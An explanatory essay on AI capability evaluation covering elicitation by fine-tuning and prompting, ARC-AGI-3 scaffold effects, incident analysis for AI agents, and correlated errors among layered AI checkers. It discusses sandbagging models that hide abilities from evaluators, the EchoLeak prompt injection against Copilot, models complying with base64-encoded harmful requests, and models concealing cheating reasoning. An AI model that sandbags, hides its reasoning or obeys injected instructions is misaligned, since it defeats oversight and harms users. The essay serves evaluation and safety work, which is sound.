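Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs. Just before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records how surprising the correct answer is to it, in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/64 costs 6 bits. The measure is

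EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

where ℓᵢ is the cost of example i and L is the average cost of a new example once training has finished.

For example, suppose two models both start at 6 bits per answer and end at 0.5 after 100 examples. One drops to 0.5 after the first example. Its total is 6 + 99 × 0.5 = 55.5 bits, so its EDL is 55.5 − 50 = 5.5 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 3.25 bits, so its EDL is 325 − 50 = 275 bits. Both models have the same starting and final scores, but the second absorbed 50 times as much information. The first behaves like a model that could already respond in several ways, with the example only indicating which one was wanted.

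*Bits That Count* (2026) confirmed the pattern in real models. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar standard, and controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model knew beforehand. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

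However, a small amount of information doesn't prove that the ability was already there, because some abilities, such as winning at noughts and crosses, take very little information to learn. Learning an answer format can also look like a hidden ability suddenly appearing, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. Their measure depends on the training procedure, so evaluators have to keep that fixed when they compare models. The measure and a control together are much more convincing than either alone.

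Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it matters more when users don't have access to the weights. If they can only type prompts, a prompt might also reveal an ability that fine-tuning reveals, but they can't train the model to gain one it lacks. If the weights are public, anyone who can afford the training can do it, so an ability that is cheap to teach is also a danger.

### Access, examples and computing power

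OpenAI faced that situation with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, including by training it on hacking puzzles. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold for biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little harm. METR (2025) reviewed the plan and made 17 recommendations, under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve what METR published.

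Outside testers can rarely do this themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says that they don't always have the access that training requires, and that fine-tuning may be impractical for messy, open-ended tasks where nobody can write a perfect answer. It adds that training a reasoning model to copy another model's solutions may disrupt its distinctive way of working through a problem. That could make a capable model look worse.

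Computing power is a smaller obstacle when one example is enough, but the amount needed grows with the number of dangerous abilities being tested. Oak's result means that an evaluator can't rely on one round of training to bring out every hidden ability. Each may need its own examples, training run and control. Even then, fine-tuning doesn't show what a model could do with better tools or a better scaffold.

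### Do locked models resemble natural cases?

Researchers have trained nearly all of these models to underperform, which may make the problem look too easy. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to do the tasks well, so the models needed little change to give good answers again. To test whether this mattered, they also trained small networks that were locked from the start. Recovering these networks' ability took two to four times as many examples, though still not many.

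Roger and Greenblatt reply that artificial locks could make hidden abilities seem either harder or easier to recover than they would be in other models. A model that underperforms by accident may be easier to fix than a locked one, because ordinary fine-tuning tends to spread to other tasks and nothing is working against that spread. It may also be harder to fix, because it may be less able to produce good answers than a model that was trained to give them. They are more cautious about a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals, since it might influence what it learns from the training. They consider their results moderate evidence that such a model couldn't hide its abilities effectively on tasks like these.

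Taylor and Bloom give a similar answer about the contest. A natural sandbagger would probably have to reason about when to hold back, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. The artificial models may therefore be unusually hard to detect, but they may also be unusually easy to unlock.

At least one example is less artificial. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2025) reports that Mistral Large underperformed in one setting without being told to, and that adding random noise to its weights restored its full performance. This supports the idea that abilities can be hidden without anyone deliberately locking them. But the method has been unreliable. Noise failed on all eleven models Le and colleagues tried, and in the contest's follow-up it often improved models that weren't holding back.

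### Reporting a test that used only prompts

A prompted score is a lower bound on what a model can do. An evaluator who used only prompting should therefore write "the model solved 2 of 40 tasks with these prompts", not "the model cannot do these tasks". The evaluator should also state whether they tested the released model or a helpful-only version, and how many prompts and attempts the model got.

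The report should also explain why the evaluator didn't fine-tune the model, because a regulator should react differently to an evaluator that had no access to the weights than to one that had access and chose not to use it. If the evaluator believes that prompting brought out the model's full ability, the report should give the evidence, such as a closely related task on which fine-tuning hardly changed the score.

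The report should also state how far the score is from any capability threshold it is used to assess. In the sandbagging contest, a single demonstration raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and Oak's hacking score by about 35. If a prompted score is only 10 points short of a threshold, the evaluator has little basis for saying the model is below it.

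## The same model under different prompts and test set-ups

Changing only the prompt and the software around a model may change its score as much as fine-tuning its weights does.

The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI on unfamiliar problems. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but leading models scored under 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

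### How ARC-AGI-3 works

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things, over several levels that build on one another.

A typical person might fail some of the games, despite the claim that people can solve all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two of them completed every level. Six or more people did so on many of the games.

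An AI's score on each level it completes is

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

with a cap for very efficient play. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25%, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finished only the first level, with about 3.7 times as many moves as a person, would score 0.5%. That was the best overall result at launch, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model got nowhere.

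### What differed between the set-ups

In the standard set-up, every model gets the same short prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has no extra tools. It replies with a move and can still see that reply on the next turn. Leading models also reason privately before they reply, but the standard set-up discards that reasoning after each move, so only what the model wrote in its reply carries over.

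OpenAI objected to this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings in its own interface. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off. In one game, no model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

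François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that software built for the benchmark is off limits, but that general settings open to every customer are fair. ARC Prize now also tests models in an adapted set-up that uses such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
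|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning turned off (the bottom row), the model should have little private reasoning to lose, yet the gap between the set-ups is still more than 60 points. So the handling of long conversations probably explains much of the difference. Oddly, the model did better in the standard set-up with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because with reasoning off it did its thinking in the reply, which the set-up keeps. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, though, so some of this could be chance.

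### Which score answers which question

ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models through one minimal interface, and the adapted set-up to see how well each performs with the features its developer designed for it. The standard score is a fair but narrow measure of whether a model can cope when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

ARC Prize's test procedure is less fair as a comparison between models and people. In its testing policy, the organization says that it tries to give humans and AI exactly the same procedure. But people remember why they made their last move, while the models lost their reasoning after every move, so the same procedure put the models at a disadvantage. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

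The adapted score is usually the better guide for a safety decision, because anyone who pays for OpenAI's interface can turn on the same settings. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 30% on a test like this one, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far below it in the standard set-up and above it with two settings changed.

A model can also score below its full ability in the adapted set-up. Before launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tried the scaffolds on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a scaffold and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. The Foundation concluded that such scaffolds are a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence, because the gains don't carry over to new games. That is reasonable given what it wants to measure, but someone assessing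 danger would care about the 97.1%. Although the people who built the scaffold supplied part of the strategy, an attacker could build one too.

### Changes in wording that mean nothing to a person

An evaluator who writes one clear prompt and records the result assumes that instructions clear to people are the best instructions for a model, or close to the best. Early research gave good reason to doubt this. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of a task the same and changed only layout details that a person would hardly notice, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation between a label and its text. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, accuracy on one task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive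 to format.

Sclar and colleagues also found that a prompt format's performance with one model correlated only weakly with its performance with another. Giving every model the same prompt therefore doesn't make a comparison neutral, because the prompt may suit one model better than the others.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the prompt, and some of the original effect may have come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Much of the variation came from strict scoring rules that marked a correct answer wrong when the model phrased it unexpectedly. When another model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less and the models' ranking was more stable.

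An average can still hide large effects on single questions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, put difficult science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o many times, sometimes politely and sometimes as an order. GPT-4o did much better on some questions when asked politely and much better on others when ordered, but the differences mostly cancelled out over the whole test. That is reassuring for a benchmark of 200 questions, but a safety test built around five dangerous tasks may be too small for the effects to cancel out.

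### Prompts that a person would not write

People's sense of what makes a clear instruction can be an unreliable guide to which prompt works best. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly propose new prompts based on how earlier ones had scored. On school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2 scored 71.8% with the well-known instruction "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with the best prompt from the search, which told it to take a deep breath first. A person could have written that prompt, but would have had no reason to expect it to help a computer program.

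In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) ran a similar search for Meta's Llama 2 70B. The best prompt for one set of mathematics questions addressed the model as if it were on the bridge of a starship and had it begin its answer as a captain's log, even though the questions had nothing to do with space.

A search can also leave words behind altogether. A model converts each token (a word or word fragment) into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. Researchers can skip the tokens and adjust the vectors directly. They put n adjustable vectors, P, in front of the input, keep the model's weights fixed, and look for

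P* = the P that minimises Σ −log Pr(yᵢ | P, xᵢ)

where each xᵢ is an example question and yᵢ its correct answer. Every prompt of n tokens is one possible value of P, so on those examples the best vectors give a fit at least as good as any wording of the same length. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant found that for models with billions of parameters this method came close to fine-tuning the whole model.

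The vectors usually don't correspond to any readable instruction. In *Prompt Waywardness* (2022), Khashabi and colleagues searched for vectors that solved one task but were closest to the words of an unrelated text. That text could even describe a different task. They found such vectors for arbitrary texts, and performance stayed within about 2% of the best they could get. Someone who translated these vectors into the nearest words would have read instructions unrelated to the task the vectors solved.

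Learned vectors, like fine-tuning, require access to the model's internals, and they may give the model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had.

Prompts can improve without becoming strange. GEPA, a 2025 method by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, has a model read records of its failures and rewrite its own instructions. The resulting prompts are long, detailed and quite readable, and on several tasks they helped more than reinforcement learning did. The search improved them by repeatedly examining what had gone wrong, and a careful person could have written much the same instructions.

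When models write for themselves, they sometimes drop ordinary prose. GPT-6 Astra's notes on one ARC-AGI-3 game recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs stand for coloured mechanisms. The company Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone award with a small open model that receives the game state as Python variables and plays by writing and running code. A person would find it miserable to play this way, but it may be easier than looking at a grid for a model that has learned from a great deal of code. This counts against the assumption, described by Ibrahim and Cheng, that humanlike approaches such as reasoning in natural language work best.

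### How METR prepares a model for testing

Before METR measures a new model's time horizon, it runs the model on a small development set of tasks rather than relying on a single clear prompt. Staff study how the model behaves, choose a scaffold, and correct failures unrelated to the ability being tested. They then run the model on a separate, larger test set and afterwards check whether it had enough tokens to finish. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

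A test setting can make a model seem much less capable than it is. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 7.9% on 500 competition mathematics problems with its long reasoning mode turned on. On 93% of the problems, it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. With the mode turned off, it scored between 44% and 52%. People usually do no worse when they have longer to think, so an evaluator might assume that the long reasoning mode gives the fairest test. The evaluator could correct this mistake by reading a few transcripts.

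METR needs a separate test set because the score of the best prompt among many tends to overstate the model's ability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 59% by luck, but the same prompt would average 50% on new tasks. The evaluator can avoid this error by picking the prompt on the development set and reporting its score on the test set.

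METR compared its own scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the commercial scaffolds for programming, and found no significant difference. Many programmers think METR's scaffolds must hold models back, since AI companies have put far more work into their own. The result is also surprising given the 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3. One likely reason is that METR's scaffolds already give the model tools and a working memory, and its staff have fixed the obvious problems, so a more polished scaffold may add little. METR could also have missed a moderate difference, because its measurements are imprecise.

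So an evaluator probably gains more from checking that a set-up includes everything the model depends on than from refining it. This is hard to do by intuition, because the model may depend on something no person would need to ask for.

### The case for ordinary prompts

Developers train assistants to follow ordinary requests, and nearly everyone uses them that way. If an evaluator wants to know what a model will do for a customer, or for a novice who wants to make something dangerous, plain-language requests are the right sample to test. Testing with a starship prompt that adds a few points would measure how the model performs under a prompt that users hardly ever write.

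Developers also build successful prompting tricks into their products. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a way for outside researchers to prompt older models, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. A special prompt that helps this year may be unnecessary next year because the model already behaves that way without it. The developers' deliberate work therefore makes the premise about clear instructions more accurate over time.

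The ARC-AGI-3 results don't contradict this argument, because ARC Prize describes the two set-ups as differing in what the model could carry forward, not in how clearly anyone explained the game. The evidence against clear wording comes mostly from models that are several years old.

But even the newest models sometimes misunderstand ordinary requests. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted, and that it is very useful to people who know how to engage with it. If so, testing it with plain requests shows what most users will get but underestimates what a skilled user could get.

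The argument is weakest for capability tests that concern determined attackers. Attackers can try many set-ups, and once one of them finds a scaffold that works well, others can easily copy it. Tufa Labs' entry was open source, so anyone can now use it. An evaluator who tests only plain requests is in effect assuming that nobody will publish a better set-up while the model is in use.

### The price of tuning each model

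Careful tuning takes money and staff time. A full run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, so trying ten set-ups on the whole test would cost at least $170,000. METR avoids most of this expense by tuning on a few tasks. A better set-up can also cost less to run. At maximum reasoning effort, the adapted run cost $17,332 and the standard run $26,098.

A scaffold can also contain the answers. To show this, the ARC Prize Foundation released one that uses no intelligence and scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. Real cases are harder to recognise, because a builder who has seen the public games may include a useful hint without meaning to. This is why ARC Prize keeps most of its games private and METR keeps its test set separate from the tasks it uses for tuning.

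The set-up affects comparisons between models most. In the standard set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one score for each model, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% in the standard set-up and 97.5% in its adapted one. Chollet acknowledged that giving each company's model its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

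The results table doesn't show which set-up produced each score. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in under two months. But the July score comes from the standard set-up and the September score from the adapted one. In the standard set-up, the gain was about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still remarkable, but anyone using the table to judge how fast AI is improving would greatly overestimate the pace. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9%, although ARC Prize had published both scores on the day of the launch and did not claim that the model was generally intelligent.

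An evaluator could give each model the same amount of tuning, such as one engineer for one week, and report the result next to the score from a fixed set-up. The comparison might still be unfair, because OpenAI knew which two settings GPT-5.6 Sol needed, having built them, while an outside engineer might have spent the week rewording the prompt instead.

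## Incident analysis with categories from human error research

Even careful testing misses some failures, which are discovered only once people are using the system. Incident analysis means working out why a failure happened in order to prevent the next one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method adapted from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators have long sorted human errors into categories.

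The method's categories describe how people make mistakes, even though the method seems not to depend on how an AI thinks. An investigator who uses these categories to choose a repair may be assuming that the AI makes mistakes the way people do.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason became interested in errors in the early 1970s, when his cat howled for food while he was making tea and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) retells the story from one of Reason's books. Reason knew how to do both tasks, but he was thinking about something else and mixed part of one routine into the other.

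He went on to define an error as a planned series of actions that fails to reach its goal for some reason other than chance. He divided unsafe acts into categories, each of which presupposes something about the person:

| Category | Example | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Putting cat food in the teapot | An intention that differs from the action |
| Lapse | Forgetting to lower the landing gear | A memory that held the step and didn't supply it in time |
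| Mistake | Following the wrong emergency procedure correctly | A judgement about the situation, which led to a plan |
| Violation | Flying a forbidden low-level route | Knowledge of the rule and a motive for breaking it |

Reason began studying violations after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A slip by the reactor's operators let its power fall too low, and they then deliberately continued their experiment. He had to consider motives and rules, as well as failures of thinking, to explain why they continued.

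*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) turned these ideas into a scheme for analysing aircraft accidents, first developed from more than 300 US naval cases. An investigator starts with the unsafe act and works backwards through three more levels: the crew's condition (such as fatigue, overconfidence or a head cold), their supervision, and the organisation's decisions. In 1972, for example, an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades because its crew were busy with a burnt-out indicator light and nobody was watching the altitude. An investigator could record a failure of attention as the unsafe act and, one level back, poor coordination.

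The label matters because it suggests a remedy. *On error management*, a paper on lessons from aviation, recommends technical training for lack of skill, team training for poor decisions, and examining the culture or the procedures when people break rules.

Reason thought that investigators too often looked no further than the individual. In *Human error* (2000), he explains that people who blame carelessness or forgetfulness respond with posters, extra procedures and discipline. He preferred to change working conditions, because the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. This part of his approach depends much less on how the individual's mind works.

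### What investigators should examine when an agent fails

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, standing instructions and scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to one use and include a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes, and Ezell and colleagues sort them into four categories taken from earlier research on human error.

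They illustrate the four with a coding assistant that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a website:

| Cognitive error | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Observation | Overlooks an existing endpoint (an address where the program receives requests) and plans a duplicate |
| Understanding | Doesn't realise that a subscription requires code to bill customers repeatedly |
| Decision-making | Builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer one |
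| Action execution | Leaves out proper error handling |

To find the causes of an incident, investigators need records that public incident databases rarely contain. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep all inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffold, including prompts, web pages and written reasoning. They also ask for the exact version and settings, a log of changes to the system, and details of what each tool did. Incident reports can leave out private information, but an official investigator should be able to get the full records and, in serious cases, re-run the incident.

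Their case study, EchoLeak, lacked these records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues can't tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An employer would treat an employee who was fooled very differently from one who was disloyal. But with Copilot, both failures could be addressed by stopping it from sending confidential data outside the company after it has read an outsider's email.

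### Do the categories imply humanlike cognition?

Ezell and colleagues describe cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's behaviour. They describe the categories as a source of hypotheses, without implying that the agent has human mental states. They add that the four steps may not match what an agent does.

Some entries describe things anyone can check, such as an agent creating a second endpoint when one already existed. But the detailed list in the appendix also includes forgetting a goal, getting distracted from it, and expecting the wrong information. None of these is visible in the output, so an investigator can only infer them from experience with people.

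Ezell and colleagues recommend the categories for explaining why agents misbehave, not just describing how. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that an accident model's assumptions shape the analysis and then its results. Saying that an agent "got distracted" assumes very little if it only prompts an investigator to look for irrelevant text in the input, but responding by telling the agent to concentrate assumes that it gets distracted the way a person does. Ezell and colleagues mostly avoid this assumption, because the repairs they mention, such as filtering inputs and blocking malicious websites, address system and contextual factors.

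### Testing the labels one at a time

To call the duplicate endpoint an observation failure, an investigator must show that the first endpoint was in the text the model received. The agent may never have opened the file, or the scaffold may have passed on only the beginning of it. The model's exact input would show whether the first endpoint was there. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep that input, but their table of useful records links user prompts and outside information only to contextual factors, not to cognitive errors. An investigator who followed the table could report an observation failure without checking whether the model had received the first endpoint.

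Their observation category also includes inadequate memory, the nearest equivalent of Reason's lapse. In spring 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began to seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic traced this to a change on 26 March that was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Willison (2026) writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves were not to blame. A checklist, more sleep or a reminder from the co-pilot may help a forgetful pilot, but telling Claude to remember its earlier reasoning would not have helped, because that reasoning was no longer in its input.

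The understanding category can mislead in a different way. Some models have complied with harmful requests written in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, but refused the same requests in plain English. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure to recognise the encoded text as a malicious request. But a model that gives a useful answer must have decoded the request well enough to follow it. Perhaps it was trained to refuse only requests in ordinary language. An investigator could check by asking the model, in a separate run, to translate the string and say whether the request is harmful. If it gets both right, training it to read base64 is the wrong remedy and might make it better at carrying out such requests. The developer should instead train it to refuse encoded requests, or add a step that decodes them before they are filtered.

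Agents often write down their reasons, which can help investigators diagnose decision errors, but Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action. Suppose the coding assistant writes that it built its own card form because the customer wanted a distinctive design. That explanation suggests telling the assistant that security matters more than appearance. To test the explanation first, the investigator can run the task again with a note that the customer doesn't care about design. If the assistant still builds its own form, the stated reason probably wasn't the cause, and the real one may be that such forms were common in the code it learned from. Shappell and Wiegmann observe that pilots who survive a flagrant violation often can't explain it either, but investigators can't repeat a pilot's flight many times with only one detail changed, as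 they can with the assistant's task.

An error is an execution error only if the action failed to carry out a plan. If the assistant's plan included error handling but its code didn't, the label fits the record. Often there is no such plan, and then the missing code could equally result from a bad decision or from not understanding that card payments sometimes fail. A test that submits a declined card would catch the fault whichever label is right.

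Ezell and colleagues have no category for violations, though they do include choosing the wrong goal. An investigator can show that an agent broke a rule in its instructions, but "violation" also implies a motive, which may not be clear from the log. Discipline, a common remedy for people, is also hard to apply to AI agents. The closest equivalent is training that penalises the behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide that reasoning.

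### When two checkers miss the same failure

Reason's work also influences how developers try to prevent incidents. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. An accident gets through only when the holes in every slice line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends such layered defences for general-purpose AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) justifies them on the grounds that no single safety technique is reliable enough. In practice, one model may do a task while a second checks its actions and a third checks the result.

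How much a second checker helps depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. If each misses a share p of dangerous actions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. Out of 1,000 such actions, both will miss 10 if their errors are independent, 55 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 100 if they always fail together. A developer who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.5 will expect the second checker to stop 90% of what the first one misses, but it will stop only 45%.

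Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The 33% baseline is low, since some wrong answers are plausible to everyone. But if two checkers make the same error, it gets through just as easily whether the cause is a hard question or similar training.

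In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges who would provide as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02%.

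The correlation was higher among stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, two such judges with an 8% error rate would both be wrong about 4.8% of the time, over seven times the 0.64% expected from independent judges. The correlation estimate comes from only 400 comparisons, in which each model made about 30 errors. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate it, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong key. Adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation, but Hossain and colleagues tested this only on weaker models, which made far more errors of their own.

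### Are people any more independent?

People's errors aren't independent either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately from the same specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. A recent study ran a similar experiment with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that in that study, a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

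Independence would be a poor assumption even for human checkers. The humanlike assumption is that models from different companies differ as much as people with different backgrounds do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide as much information as four to six independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate probably makes people look too independent, because Kohli drew the labels at random from a pool and so couldn't detect pairs of annotators who think alike. Kohli also treated the majority answer of those same annotators as correct. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people, though the human figures come from earlier research on different questions.

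Adding a weaker model can reduce the overlap in errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, but the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. By a rough calculation, one leading and one small model would both be wrong about 3.6% of the time, not much better than the 4.8% for two leading models. If either checker could stop an action, the small one would also cause many false alarms.

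Developers can also look for models that produce text differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the outputs of 38 models in pairs to measure their similarity, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After correcting for popular wrong answers, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much shared failure as the pairs that differed least. Both groups still failed together more often than would be expected by chance.

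A check that isn't a language model, such as a program that tests the result or a permission that blocks deletion, may help more. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that the average correlation can hide the value of such a check if it helps in only a few cases. For example, one system uses a logic program only when five models split three to two. This would not help with failures on which all five models agree. To measure those, a developer needs to plant known failures and count how many get past every layer.

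### The value of a shared vocabulary

Investigators have good reasons to keep using categories from human error research. Aviation's scheme is based on hundreds of accidents and helps investigators look beyond the last thing that went wrong. If an agent deletes a company's records, investigators using the scheme will also ask who gave the agent permission to delete them, why there was no backup, and whether a deadline led someone to skip a review. An AI developer might not think to ask these questions, and answering them requires no assumptions about the agent's mind.

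Familiar categories can also distinguish incidents that technical categories would group together. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and one in which the vehicle misidentified a stop sign. A database might list both as collisions in unfamiliar conditions, but the labels "failed to detect" and "misunderstood" distinguish them. With enough incidents from different companies, such labels could reveal patterns that no single developer would see.

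That only works if different investigators use the labels the same way. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, most of them in healthcare policy and quality management, who said they knew Reason's model well. They interpreted about two thirds of 23 statements as Perneger did, compared with the half expected from guessing. Only three in ten recognised that a front-line worker's error is one of the holes in the model. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger's own reading was the standard, so the exact figure means little. But if specialists disagree this much about a model of human accidents, a database of AI incidents should have two people label each log separately and report how often they agree.

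### What it would cost to classify by component

Investigators could instead classify an incident by what someone would have to change to prevent it, whether that is a line in the instructions, a missing piece of input, a tool, a permission or the model itself. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code complaints works this way. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely between users because three changes had overlapped:

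| Date | Change | What a human-error label might say |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Lack of effort |
| 26 March | Older reasoning deleted at every turn, by mistake | Memory lapse |
| 16 April | New instruction to write less, which worsened the code | Carelessness |

The labels in the last column all identify the model as the source of the problem, but its weights hadn't changed. An engineer can see from each entry in the middle column what to undo.

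This approach needs complete records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Under a 30-day limit, logs from 4 March would have disappeared 17 days before Anthropic resolved the last of the three problems on 20 April. Storing logs for longer costs more money and puts more private conversations at risk of theft.

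Re-running incidents is also expensive. If an agent fails in 10% of runs, an investigator needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Showing that a repair cuts the rate from 10% to 2% takes about 140 runs with the repair and 140 without. At $5 a run, testing one suspected cause this way costs $1,400, plus an engineer's time to build imitation tools so that the agent doesn't delete the real records again. Outside investigators would also need access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

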